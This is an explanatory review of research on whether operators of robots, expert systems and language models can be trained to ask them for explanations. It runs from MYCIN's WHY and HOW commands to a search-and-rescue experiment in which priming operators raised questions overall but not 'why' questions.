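# Training Operators to Ask AI Systems for Explanations

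## What does it mean to ask an AI system for an explanation?

People who supervise robots, software agents or language models can often question them as they work. An explanation request is a question, usually "why" or "why not", about the reason for something the system did, decided or recommended. There is a small body of research on whether operators (the people who supervise, direct or work alongside such a system) can learn to make these requests well. It draws on psychology, computer science and human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

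Suppose a robot is searching a flooded factory for trapped workers. An operator outside follows it on a video feed and holds a floor plan showing the agreed route from the pump room to the boiler room to the store. The robot sends "Pump room clear, boiler room next." A minute later, the video shows it rolling past the boiler room door. The operator types "Where are you?" and the robot replies "East corridor, outside the store." This gives the robot's location but doesn't explain the change of route, so the operator types "Why did you skip the boiler room?" The robot replies that a fallen shelf blocks the door and that it will try the other entrance after the store.

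A status request asks about the current state of the task or the system, so a position reading is enough to answer "Where are you?" An explanation request, such as "Why did you skip the boiler room?", can only be answered with a reason. The word "why" usually distinguishes the two, but not always. In *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021) sorted the messages that people typed to a search robot. They treated "What about room 212?" as an implied "why", since the person wanted to know why the robot had passed the room by, but classified "Did we search room E0?" as an ordinary request for information.

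### The terms, from the same exchange

Teammates push information when they send it unasked, as the robot did with "Pump room clear, boiler room next," and pull it when they ask for it, as the operator did with "Where are you?" Researchers use the balance between pushing and pulling to measure how well a team works. The anticipation ratio, as Butchibabu (2016) describes it, is the total number of a team's communications divided by the number that are requests. A high ratio means that teammates send a good deal of information before anyone asks for it, which saves them some talking. A "why" question is also a pull in the everyday sense, but Chiou and colleagues did not count "why" questions as pulls, so "more pulling" in their results means more questions of other kinds.

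A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, used to predict what it will do. Once the operator has heard about the shelf, they can expect the robot to pass any blocked door and come back to it later. Situation awareness concerns the present moment. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US expert committee's report focused largely on military operations, uses a standard three-level definition: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. The operator perceives that the robot is outside the store, comprehends that nobody has searched the boiler room, and projects that the robot will try again from the other side. Teammates share situation awareness when they have the same understanding of the things they both need to know. They don't share it if the operator marks the boiler room as done while the robot still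 has it listed to search later.

A contrastive question asks why one thing happened instead of another that the asker expected: "Why did you go to the store instead of the boiler room?" Philosophers call the expected alternative the foil. According to the survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), most writers on the subject hold that every "why" question has a foil, even when the asker leaves it out. When it is left out, the person answering may assume a different one. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, retell the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied that the money was there. The questioner had meant "instead of not robbing them", but Sutton answered "instead of robbing somewhere else".

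Besch and Gerstenberg tested how listeners infer a foil that the questioner leaves unstated. They gave 200 people fifteen short scenarios. One group picked the foil they thought a questioner had in mind, and other groups judged what was likely to happen next, what was most similar to the actual event, or what could have happened instead now that the outcome was known. Judgments of what could have happened instead matched the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for prior expectation. People seem to work out what would have surprised the asker. The researchers then gave the same task to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the most common human choice in twelve of the fifteen scenarios, GPT-5.2 in ten, and two small models in six and five. Random guessing among the three options would give about five. GPT-5.2 dates from 2025,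 and newer models may well do better. Still, naming the foil takes the operator only a few words and removes the need to guess.

Calibrated reliance, which many papers call appropriate reliance, means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. If the robot now reports "Store clear," a well-calibrated operator marks the store as clear if that is true, and sends the robot back if the video shows a boot behind the racks. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish reliance from trust. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour that an observer can record case by case.

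### What a display shows and what an explanation adds

The National Academies distinguish two parts of what makes an AI system understandable to the person overseeing it. Display transparency gives a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. Explainability gives, after the fact, the logic, process, factors or reasoning behind an action or recommendation. A live map of the robot's position and next room would be an example of display transparency. With it, the operator would not have needed to ask "Where are you?", but could not have learned about the shelf.

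This matters for training because a designer can remove many status requests by improving the screen. Spending hours teaching people to ask for something that a dot on a map could show them makes little sense. The reasons for unexpected behaviour are harder to put on a screen in advance, though not impossible. The National Academies cite an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which adding an agent's reasoning to the display, without anyone having to ask for it, raised correct use of its advice by 11% and correct rejection of it by 12%. So the two parts are less distinct in a working interface than in theory, because the interface can provide explanations, like status updates, either automatically or on request.

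When time is short, the committee expects the display to support the decision at hand and explanations mainly to improve the operator's mental model. It also mentions that operators may ask for an explanation to check the system's reasoning, as a teacher checks a student's. An operator who doubts what the system reports may type the same "why" as one who simply wants to know.

### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

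Users could question a computer program about its reasoning as early as the 1970s. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, advised doctors on infectious diseases. It was an expert system, which applied if-then rules taken from specialists to reach its conclusions. During a consultation, it asked the doctor a series of questions, and the doctor could type WHY or HOW before answering.

WHY returned the reason the program needed the information it had just requested. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints a sample in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The reply to WHY began with the program's current goal, to find the category of the organism. It then listed the facts already established (the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen) and showed the rule that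 needed the missing fact. If the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there was "strongly suggestive evidence" for one family of bacteria. Typing WHY again returned the reason for finding the category, which was that it would help to identify the organism.

HOW went down the chain instead. The doctor typed HOW and the number of a fact in MYCIN's reply, and MYCIN returned the rules that had established the fact, with a figure for the certainty of each conclusion. If the fact had come from the doctor's answer to a question, MYCIN replied "You said so", followed by the number of the question.

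WHY began as RULE, a debugging command that Edward Shortliffe had added to MYCIN to print the current rule in programming code. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team realised that showing a doctor the same rule in English would partly justify the question MYCIN was asking. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added HOW. MYCIN also accepted typed questions about its decisions, such as why it had ruled out streptococcus. It matched the words in these questions against a dictionary of about 1,400 entries and some fifty sentence patterns.

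MYCIN kept a record of every rule it tried and drew its replies from that record. Its explanations were therefore faithful, meaning that they described the process that had produced the output rather than merely sounding plausible, but they were not always good. The program could display a rule without being able to explain the medical mechanism that made it true, which was a serious gap for students. It also misinterpreted what users wanted to know. The Stanford group found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before.

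Scott and colleagues wanted novices to be able to use the facility without first spending much time learning how to request explanations. That is a reasonable aim for a designer, and it leaves the work of making a request succeed to the program. Training operators shifts some of that work to them.

### Menus, buttons and free text

Operators can now make a request by menu, by button or in free text. A menu offers questions that the system can answer. Taylor, Knudsen and Holt, in *Explaining Agent Behavior*, built one for simulated military pilots in 2006. The user clicked on an aircraft or a goal on the screen and saw the questions that made sense at that moment. They chose this design partly because typed language is difficult to interpret. Their question types included both "Why didn't you fire your missile?" and "Where is the enemy contact?", so users could request explanations and status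 through the same interface. A button is simpler still because it sends one fixed question, much like MYCIN's WHY.

With a language model that accepts free text, the operator can phrase the question about the boiler room in almost any way. The model will almost always reply fluently, but the reply may be wrong. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), which presents 1,893 questions that people have for household robots, warns that a model without the relevant logs may produce plausible language unrelated to what the robot did. MYCIN, by contrast, understood few phrasings but answered from its own records.

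The interface also changes what operators need to learn. A menu shows them that they can ask and supplies the wording, so they only have to learn when to ask and how to interpret the reply. With an empty text box, they also have to remember that they can ask, decide what they want to know, and phrase the question clearly enough to get the right answer. A course that works for one interface may therefore not help much with the other.

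### What training could change, and how to judge it

Chiou and colleagues break a request into five steps: working out what information is missing, forming the question, sending it, watching for the reply and processing it. Information that arrives without a request requires only the last two steps. Training could target several of these steps.

Training could change how often people ask, so that an operator who would have watched the robot pass the boiler room without typing anything now asks a question. It could change what people ask, so that someone who stops at "Where are you?" goes on to "Why the store instead of the boiler room?" Or it could change what they do with the answer, such as marking the boiler room as unsearched, noting the second entrance and checking the video to see whether there really is a shelf. Changing one of these does not guarantee a change in the others. In the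 one experiment that tests such training directly, the search-and-rescue study by Chiou and colleagues, trained operators asked more questions but did not ask more "why" questions.

Counting questions shows whether operators have started asking for explanations, but researchers need to measure the operators' work to find out whether asking helps. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) recommends evaluating the person and the AI as one system. In a search task, team performance can be the share of victims whose location and condition the operator records correctly, and shared situation awareness can be the accuracy of the operator's map. Researchers should also measure workload, since every question takes attention away from the video feed. To find out whether explanations have improved an operator's mental model of the AI, Mueller and colleagues suggest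 asking the operator to predict what the AI will decide, and interviewing them afterwards.

Measuring calibrated reliance requires two figures, which *From Process to Evidence* (2026) gives as how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. A single figure can mislead badly. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time and participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of trials and corrected a mistake in only 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to add an error as to remove one. The overall override rate alone could be mistaken for healthy scepticism. Changing the interface affected how often participants accepted correct advice but did not detectably improve how often they caught bad advice. Training that only made operators more suspicious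 could easily do similar harm, by leading them to reject more correct advice without catching more mistakes.

Trust is the outcome to be most careful with. It is easy to measure with questionnaires, but the National Academies report that explanations can raise it even when they contain no meaningful new information, sometimes to the point of over-reliance. Chiou and colleagues could treat high trust as appropriate because their robot was designed not to make mistakes. If a robot sometimes reported an occupied room as clear, the same score could mean that operators trusted it too much.

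## Do operators ask for explanations when no one has taught them to?

Training people to ask for explanations is worthwhile only if they ask too rarely without it. Busy operators seem to ask rarely. The pilot participants in Chiou and colleagues' study rarely asked the search robot anything, and health professionals in a simulated emergency unit only occasionally used the explanations available to them. People who sit down with a chatbot built to explain a prediction, however, send it a dozen messages or more. No single figure describes how often people ask, because the rate depends heavily on what else they have to do and how much effort a question takes.

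### A triage task with explanations on offer

In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), seven health professionals sorted emergency unit patients during a simulated pandemic, sending each one to intensive care, to a general ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. Each professional first handled sixteen patients alone and then worked with a software agent under three team designs, always in the same order.

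In the advice design, the agent recommended a destination and the expert decided. In the shared design, the agent handled routine patients and passed cases that raised a moral problem to the expert, such as two people needing the last intensive care bed. The expert could overrule this division of work. In the autonomous design, the agent decided everything while the expert watched and could not intervene.

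In the shared and autonomous designs, a simple agent gave each patient 3, 2 or 1 points for severe, average or mild symptoms. It then added or subtracted 0.25 for age, profession, gender and family situation, according to priorities the expert had set in a questionnaire. A score of 2.5 or more meant intensive care. The interface displayed some reasons beside the patient's details and gave others on request, so "using" an explanation in this study includes reading one as well as asking for one.

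The experts' main stated reason for not requesting explanations was time pressure. One complained that "all that text took too much time to read". Another, watching the autonomous agent, said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". In the shared design, two experts left patients with the agent without reviewing its reasons because reviewing took too long. Afterwards, all seven called the explanations useful, though they had barely used them. Their average rating in the advice design was 3.38 out of 5, not far above the midpoint.

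Some experts had reasons besides time pressure for not using explanations. One ignored them in the advice design because the agent seemed to represent other doctors, which is how the experts generally saw its advice. "All those other doctors probably know best," one said. The advice actually came from ten non-experts whom the researchers had asked to assign care to each patient. These experts apparently felt no need to ask where the advice came from, though it was well worth asking. In the autonomous design, some saw little point in requesting reasons for decisions they had no part in.

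Van der Waa and colleagues relied on interviews and on what the experts said aloud as they worked. They report no counts of requests, so "only occasionally" is an impression. The experts also used the designs in a fixed order, which makes it hard to separate the effect of each design from practice or tiredness.

### Counting requests in expert systems

Researchers had started counting requests well before this, in expert systems for accountants. In a 1993 dissertation, *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, Dhaliwal pointed out that designers since MYCIN had assumed that users needed explanations, without evidence that anyone used them. Dhaliwal gave 80 novices and experts a financial analysis system that offered three types of explanation: How (the steps it took to reach a conclusion), Why (the justification for the conclusion) and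 Strategic (its overall approach). People used How and Why significantly more than Strategic. They also used explanations of the system's conclusions significantly more than explanations of the input information, which were offered beforehand.

Novices and experts used a similar proportion of the available explanations but preferred different types. Mao's 1995 dissertation, *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations*, found a similar difference in computer logs of 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students. The professionals made a much higher percentage of their requests for How explanations than the students did, and a lower percentage for Why and Strategic explanations. Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018), in *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?*, describe an earlier experiment of the same kind, in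 which junior accountants chose more definitions and more guidance on how to do the task, while managers and partners chose more explanations of why the system was suggesting a course of action and what information it had used.

Experts seem to ask for explanations mainly to check the system's reasoning, while novices ask mainly to learn the subject. An expert who asks "How did you get that?" is requesting a reason, as is a novice who asks "Why?", so a researcher who counts only questions containing "why" could miss many of the experts' requests.

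### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies log clicks and typed questions. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), participants reviewed warnings about security flaws in software. Each warning came with a concise explanation and an optional, longer "deep dive". Only 6 of the 16 participants opened a deep dive, for a total of 12 times, while 12 opened the explanations attached to single steps of a warning, for a total of 134 times. The researchers take this to mean that the concise default answered most questions. That is plausible, but the log would look the same if participants had wanted more detail and found the deep dive too much trouble.

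Conversational systems produce much higher counts. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), 61 people assessed loan applications with a language-model assistant and sent it 1,946 messages, about 32 each. Many of these were not requests for explanations; some were greetings, and others asked whether the assistant thought an applicant was creditworthy. Only a few people asked for more than three explanations per task. Participants in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) used one of two chat systems to explore explanations of an AI model's predictions. They sent an average of 11.4 queries in 6.4 minutes with one system and 12.1 in 7.4 minutes with the other. Both studies used systems built for questions, and participants did not have a surge of patients to handle, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an operator would ask in the middle of a job.

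The rate is lower in ordinary chatbot use. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each with Claude, the company's language model, during one week in January 2026. A language model classified each conversation for eleven behaviours, and users questioned the AI's reasoning in 15.8%. The figure was 17.9% when users built on earlier replies to refine their work and 3.2% when they did not, though longer conversations also give users more chances to ask. It was 13% when Claude produced something like code or a document and 16.2% in other conversations. Anthropic suggests that finished-looking work may discourage questions, but users may also have checked the work elsewhere, for instance by running the code.

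The 15.8% is hard to judge without knowing how often the reasoning deserved a question, since users who accepted a sound argument without asking did nothing wrong. An experiment can avoid this problem by controlling when the AI is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with replies from a fictional model called Theta. Some replies contained only an answer, while others added an explanation, links to sources, or both. The researchers had generated the replies in advance with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Theta could not respond further, so the follow-up figures below measure participants' desire to ask.

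| What Theta's reply contained | Follow-up question when the answer was right | Follow-up question when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| Answer and explanation | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Answer and sources | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 12.7% | 25.6% |

Adding an explanation more than halved the share of people with a follow-up question, whether the answer was right or wrong. Participants went along with 82.8% of the wrong answers that came with an explanation and no sources, even though they still had something important to ask about. When answers came with only sources, participants were more curious about wrong answers than right ones, probably because some opened the links and found that they contradicted Theta. However, most participants (189 of 308) did not click on any sources.

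### What prompts a question

In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, a 1999 review of research mainly on expert systems, Gregor and Benbasat list three circumstances in which explanations matter to users: when they have noticed something anomalous, when they want to learn, and when they need a particular piece of knowledge to continue with the problem. An operator who sees the robot roll past the boiler room is in the first situation.

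The triage experts broadly fit this account. Van der Waa and colleagues report that the most common trigger for a request was a mismatch between the agent's decision and the expert's own first judgment. But of the five experts who said they read explanations in the autonomous design, only two did so just when they disagreed. The other three said they read them out of general curiosity, unrelated to the particular decision.

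Disagreement doesn't always lead people to ask for an explanation either. In the advice design, when the agent's advice differed from their own view, many of the experts took that as a sign to change their decision. Dhaliwal found that people used the fewest explanations when their agreement with the system was either very high or very low. People who agree with everything have little reason to ask, and those who disagree with nearly everything may have given up on the system, although that is a guess. If that is right, operators will ask least about the systems they have given up on, even when an explanation would show them what had gone wrong.

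Agreement is probably the more dangerous case, because nothing alerts the operator when they and the system make the same mistake. People may not even read an explanation that is already in front of them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) included an attention test hidden inside an explanation, and 87% of the participants who saw it failed. The test appeared only when the AI had suggested what the participant had already chosen. People may therefore have skimmed the explanation because it confirmed their view, but the result doesn't prove this. There is no failure rate for cases where the AI disagreed, and the paper acknowledges that the test was too well hidden. The test also came in the easiest task, where everyone's first choice was correct and skipping the explanation did no harm.

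### Why people don't ask, and what training could change

Operators may not ask for explanations because they see no need, because asking takes too much time or effort, because they don't know that they can, or because they don't know what to ask. The remedies differ, and training is only sometimes the best one.

The strongest evidence concerns the effort of getting an explanation. Mao compared two systems containing the same information, one with explanations linked from the on-screen text through hypertext and the other with conventional linear text. Without any training, both novices and experts requested significantly more of the deeper explanations, which draw on knowledge of the subject, when they had the links. Outside the laboratory, *A Study of Deployed, Low-Cost Intelligent Interactive Systems* drew on interviews with 21 people and a two-week diary study with 14. Participants tended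 to feel that the benefit they expected from an explanation did not justify the effort of viewing it. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they did not, although harder questions may account for part of the gap.

Training can shorten this delay only a little. An operator may learn to phrase a question or read the reply faster, but patients still deteriorate in the meantime. Shorter explanations and better links would save more time. Sometimes operators are right not to ask, and a course that taught the triage experts to question every decision could have left more patients waiting.

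Gregor and Benbasat suggest giving explanations automatically wherever this is unobtrusive, so that operators don't have to ask. Arnold and colleagues tested this idea on 67 novice accountants during a three-day course, and found that automatic explanations did more to make them organise their knowledge like experts than explanations they had to open themselves. This is a serious alternative to training people to ask, but the attention test suggests that people can easily skip explanations they didn't request, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment an unrequested explanation made people less inclined to question a wrong answer. Designers also can't anticipate every doubt an operator will have.

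Operators who see no need for an explanation are harder to deal with because they may be right. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), people learned to use a tool for assessing whether an algorithm was fair, with optional explanations that appeared when they hovered over or clicked on parts of the screen. Some hurried through the tutorial without using the explanations, even though they did not already understand the tool, and several were overconfident. But the number of hovers and clicks did not correlate with understanding, perhaps because people hover when they are confused as well as when they are curious. More requests for explanations would therefore not by themselves have shown that users were better informed.

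Training could help overconfident operators by showing them cases in which they were sure and wrong, and by warning them that agreeing with the system proves little if both rely on the same faulty information. It could do much less for the experts who saw no point in questioning an agent they could not overrule, because what they needed was the authority to act on the answer.

Of the reasons operators don't ask for explanations, not knowing that they can is the easiest to fix, and a short demonstration might be enough. None of these studies isolates this cause, so nobody knows how common it is. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* found that about 40% of messages were based on five ready-made questions that the researchers supplied. These examples may have shown people what they could ask, or they may just have saved typing. Either way, an interface can display examples permanently for operators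 who might forget a demonstration.

Training looks more promising for operators who don't know what to ask. In *Explanation Navigator*, the explanation on the screen could not answer 77.5% of the queries. For charts that showed how a prediction changed as a single input varied, the most common mismatch (19.2%) was asking how the inputs ranked in importance, which such a chart cannot show. Participants had plenty of questions but did not match them to the right explanation, and training could teach them what each type can answer. The system could teach them this too. One of its two versions responded to 65.2% of the mismatched queries by offering an additional, better-suited explanation.

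The closest thing here to evidence that practice changes how often people ask comes from a field experiment with 41 users of a working personal financial planning system. Gregor, in *Explanation from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving*, found that people used explanations more when they had to solve a problem jointly with the system. The increase was larger among those who had explored the explanations more fully during an earlier, guided stage. Guided practice may have taught them when an explanation was worth opening, or they may have been more curious from the start, since users chose how much to explore. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to assign some operators to practise asking and others not.

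## What happened when operators were trained to question a search-and-rescue robot?

In an experiment at Arizona State University, Chiou and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to four groups of fifteen and had one group begin its practice session by asking a robot a question. These operators later asked more questions but no more "why" questions, and their teams did no better.

### A damaged building and a hidden researcher

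The robot searched a partly collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. The operator watched its video feed and marked up a paper floor plan from before the collapse. They had to record each victim's location and condition, and mark every blockage and new opening, so that a recovery team could use the map. A wooden frame over the monitor narrowed the operator's view and made them depend more on the robot.

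A trained researcher on the other side of a wall played the part of the robot, which participants believed was autonomous. This is called a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person stands in for a system that would cost too much to build. Operators could type anything into the chat. The researcher replied with scripted phrases, ignored remarks unrelated to the task, and answered irrelevant questions with "sorry, I am unable to help you with that".

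Each operator completed two 20-minute missions. The operator's map showed the robot's planned route, but each building contained four blockages and four unexpected openings that led the robot to change its plan. Chiou and colleagues added these to give operators something to ask about. The second mission was harder, with fires, more victims and a wall that collapsed as the robot went by. Some victims were in critical condition, and the orange blocks that represented them turned pink after ten minutes to show that time had run out.

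The groups differed in when the robot explained its changes of plan and, in one case, in how the practice session began.

| Group | When the robot explained a change of plan | Who opened the practice conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Always explain | Without waiting for a question, and again on request | Robot |
| Explain if asked | Only on request | Robot |
| Pull prime | Only on request | Operator |
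| Never explain | Never | Robot |

The never-explain robot still sent ordinary status updates. It met a "why" with the same polite refusal that it gave to irrelevant questions.

### Ten minutes of practice

The researchers originally planned only three of these groups. They added the pull prime group to get people to ask for explanations, because most pilot participants with the explain-if-asked robot had not asked.

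All 60 operators watched a narrated slide tutorial of about ten minutes on the task, the scoring and what they could say to the robot. They then spent about ten minutes with the robot in Minecraft, watching it move, using the chat and marking a map. The groups' training differed only in who opened the scripted conversation. The robot opened it in three groups, while in the pull-prime group a researcher prompted the operator to open it by asking the robot a question.

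Chiou and colleagues had two reasons to expect this small change to have a lasting effect. Earlier research on people working with automated agents had found that who started an exchange affected how people behaved later. Other work suggested that people's first impressions of a robot shape how they later interact with it. The researchers predicted that operators who had spoken first would keep asking questions, including "why" questions, without being told to. They also expected the extra questions to make these teams more effective than the explain-if-asked teams.

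They call the method "priming", which describes it better than "training" does. Nobody taught the operators when a reason might be useful, how to ask for one or what to do with the reply. The practice session also contained no dynamic events, such as a collapsing wall, so the operators probably had little cause to ask "why". Of the five steps in making a request, they rehearsed sending a question and reading the answer, but had hardly any practice at the first step, noticing that they lacked information.

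### The extra questions were not "why" questions

Two coders independently sorted the chat messages and agreed almost perfectly, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.88 to 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement).

Pull-prime teams asked for more information than the always-explain and explain-if-asked teams (p < 0.001 for each) and the never-explain teams (p = 0.003). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. The difference came from the operators, since the robot asked a similar number of questions in every group. Operators used their extra questions to request things like status updates and the robot's location.

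In 2022, Demir, Cohen and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *Exploration of the Impact of Interpersonal Communication and Coordination Dynamics*. Pull-prime teams exchanged an average of 58.4 messages per mission, compared with 51.1 for always explain, 46.1 for never explain and 44.9 for explain if asked. Pull-prime teams therefore exchanged 30% more messages than explain-if-asked teams, or roughly one more every 90 seconds, which is a large difference for such a slight change to a practice session.

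The p-values for pulling are probably too small, because the analysis treated each teammate's count in each mission as a separate observation, giving 240 observations from only 60 teams. Still, the pull-prime and explain-if-asked groups differed in total messages by about 1.2 standard deviations, which would be unlikely by chance even with fifteen teams in each group.

It is harder to be sure that the practice session caused the whole difference. The robot should have behaved identically in these two groups, but pull-prime teams also pushed more information than explain-if-asked teams (p = 0.012), and most pushed messages came from the robot. The always-explain robot pushed more too, because the coders counted unrequested explanations as pushes, but that does not explain the increase in the pull-prime group. Perhaps the hidden researcher became more talkative with operators who asked a lot.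 A talkative robot may also have encouraged the operators to ask, in which case the researcher's behaviour caused some of the effect. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge the robot's inconsistent pushing as a confounding factor.

The groups also differed in how well they knew Minecraft. On a scale from 0 to 7, the explain-if-asked operators rated their experience at 5.73 on average and the pull-prime operators at 4.53. People who knew the game better may have found the video easier to follow and had less need to ask where the robot was. The researchers mentioned the imbalance but did not adjust for it.

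Coders recorded an explanation whenever the robot answered a "why" question, and the researchers based their result for "why" questions on the number of explanations. This works reasonably well for the pull-prime and explain-if-asked groups, whose robot gave reasons on request. It can't be used to tell how often the never-explain operators asked "why", because their robot refused every time.

On this count, explain-if-asked operators asked "why" more often than always-explain operators (p = 0.032), and pull-prime operators probably did too (p = 0.051). That makes sense, since the always-explain robot had often given the reason before anyone could ask. Comparing the pull-prime and explain-if-asked groups isolates the effect of the practice session, and there was practically no difference between them. The published p-values imply that the explain-if-asked group was ahead by about a fifth of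 a standard error, the usual measure of how far chance alone might shift such a difference.

The data show no sign that the practice session increased the number of "why" questions, but they can't rule out a moderate increase. The margin of error is about two standard errors in each direction, so the experiment could have missed an increase nearly as large as the gap between the pull-prime and always-explain groups.

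Most pilot participants had not asked for information, but the explain-if-asked operators asked "why" as often as the primed operators did. The reason for the difference is unclear, and with only fifteen people, the group may just have included some who liked to ask. Either way, priming had less room to increase questioning than the pilot had suggested.

### No detectable gain in victims recorded or map accuracy

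The groups did not differ significantly in team performance, measured as the share of victims recorded correctly (F(3,56) = 0.44, p = 0.728). An F value below 1 means that the groups' averages were, if anything, closer together than chance would usually make them. Every group did better in the harder second mission, probably because of practice.

Shared situation awareness, scored from the blockages and openings marked on the map, also did not differ significantly overall (F(3,56) = 1.93, p = 0.136).

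These results are weaker evidence against the training than they may seem. Chiou and colleagues chose a sample of 60 to have a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but that figure applies to a test of whether the groups changed differently from the first mission to the second. The chance of detecting a simple difference between the groups was closer to 40%, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between an operator's scores in the two missions. For example, an operator's group accounted for about 9% of the variation in map accuracy, more than the 6% the researchers had planned for, yet the test could not distinguish this from chance.

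In one pairwise comparison, the always-explain teams had more accurate maps than the pull-prime teams (p = 0.020). The researchers used Fisher's least significant difference, which statisticians normally reserve for cases where the overall test is significant, and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Four groups allow six pairwise comparisons, so the simplest correction, multiplying the p-value by six, gives 0.12. However, the always-explain operators had the least Minecraft experience, at 3.27 out of 7. If experience helps with the map, the real advantage of the always-explain robot may have been larger than it looked.

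Even a solid difference here would not show that priming made the maps worse, because the always-explain and pull-prime groups had robots that behaved differently as well as different practice sessions. An operator who hears about a blocked door without asking can keep marking the map, while one who has to ask must type a question and watch for the reply.

Reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups (F(3,56) = 0.95, p = 0.424), despite the extra questions. But the average was 24.5 out of a possible 30, which left little room on the scale for an increase. Chiou and colleagues suggest that additional communication may take the place of other parts of the job without adding to the workload people report. For example, an operator who spends ten seconds typing "Where are you?" may feel no busier but still miss an opening on the video.

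Trust in the robot did not differ either, contrary to the prediction that pull-prime operators would trust it most because they exchanged more messages with it. Operators spent less than an hour with the robot, had a demanding task and received few explanations, so they may have had little chance to revise their opinion of it.

### Where the advice about "moderate" explanation comes from

Chiou and colleagues conclude that a moderate level of explanation supports teams best. If that were right, a trainer could use it to decide how often operators should ask. But the conclusion comes from two regression models, not from a comparison of the four groups. The models predict performance and map accuracy from the amount of explaining, pushing and pulling in each mission, along with trust and workload. A stepwise procedure added and removed predictors until it found the combination that best balanced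 fit and simplicity.

Both models include the number of explanations, x, and its square, which allows the predicted outcome to rise and then fall:

change in outcome = b₁x − b₂x²

This curve peaks at x = b₁ / (2 × b₂). For team performance, b₁ is 0.46 and b₂ is 0.23, so the peak is at 0.46 / (2 × 0.23) = 1.0. For map accuracy, the peak is at 8.65 / (2 × 3.80) = 1.1.

If x is the raw number of explanations, the best amount is about one per mission. In the map model, maps are 4.9 percentage points more accurate with one explanation than with none, 2.1 points more accurate with two, and 8.3 points less accurate with three. "Moderate" would then mean one answered "why" question in 20 minutes, in a building with eight possible reasons to leave the route.

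The researchers describe adding up the messages in each mission and don't mention rescaling, which suggests that the model uses raw counts. But raw counts give strange results for the robot's pushed messages. The map model has a curve for these too, with coefficients of 0.54 and −0.05, which would peak at about 5 messages per mission. The published analysis of pushing implies that the robot pushed about 22 more messages per mission than the operator did. Nearly every mission would therefore be far beyond the peak, where more pushing goes with worse maps.

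In the performance model, the signs are reversed (−0.07 and 0.01), so its curve has a low point instead of a peak. On raw counts, the low point falls at around 3 or 4 messages, and more pushing goes with better performance across almost the whole observed range. These coefficients do not fit Chiou and colleagues' statement that moderate pushing was related to better performance. The two models would lead to opposite recommendations about how much the robot should push.

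Analysts often subtract the average from a predictor before squaring it. If that happened here, the peak for explanations is about one more than the average team received. The pull-prime and explain-if-asked teams, which received the most explanations in reply to questions, might then have been closer to the ideal than the always-explain teams. That would undermine the researchers' interpretation that the always-explain teams received the right, moderate amount. The published coefficients alone are not enough to determine whether the average was subtracted.

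A more basic problem is that the count of explanations excludes those operators didn't request, which the coders classed as pushes. An always-explain operator who heard the reasons for eight changes of plan and then asked "why" once would score 1, the same as an explain-if-asked operator who heard only one reason all mission. The always-explain teams, whose count was "moderate", may therefore have heard more reasons than anyone else.

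Demir and colleagues counted unrequested explanations as well as requested ones. In their model, more explanations went with more accurate maps (p = 0.001), and, if their counts are raw, the curve never turns down. The stepwise procedure left the number of explanations out of the model of team performance because it did not help to predict it. So for the same 60 teams, the advice about maps changes from "a moderate amount" to "more" when the count includes everything the robot explained. Their model also used different predictors and transformed the accuracy scores, so the new count may not account for the whole change.

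Neither analysis shows that explanations caused the better maps. Operators chose when to ask, and someone who has lost track of the robot is likely to ask "why" more often. Confusion could therefore account for both the repeated questions and the worse maps. The models also treat each operator's two missions as if they came from different people, and choosing predictors from the same data makes the p-values too low. Even so, the original models explain only 20.7% of the variation in performance and 14.6% of the variation in map accuracy. These results don't justify training operators to a target of one "why" per mission.

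The practice session increased the number of questions operators asked to pull information, but that number does not appear in the regression model of performance, and its effect in the map model is not significant (p = 0.147). Performance was better when the operator pushed more information and when the robot pulled more. Chiou and colleagues take this to mean that teams benefit from communication in both directions, even when the task seems to call for the robot to report and the operator to ask. If so, teaching operators to give the robot information might help as much as teaching them to ask it questions.

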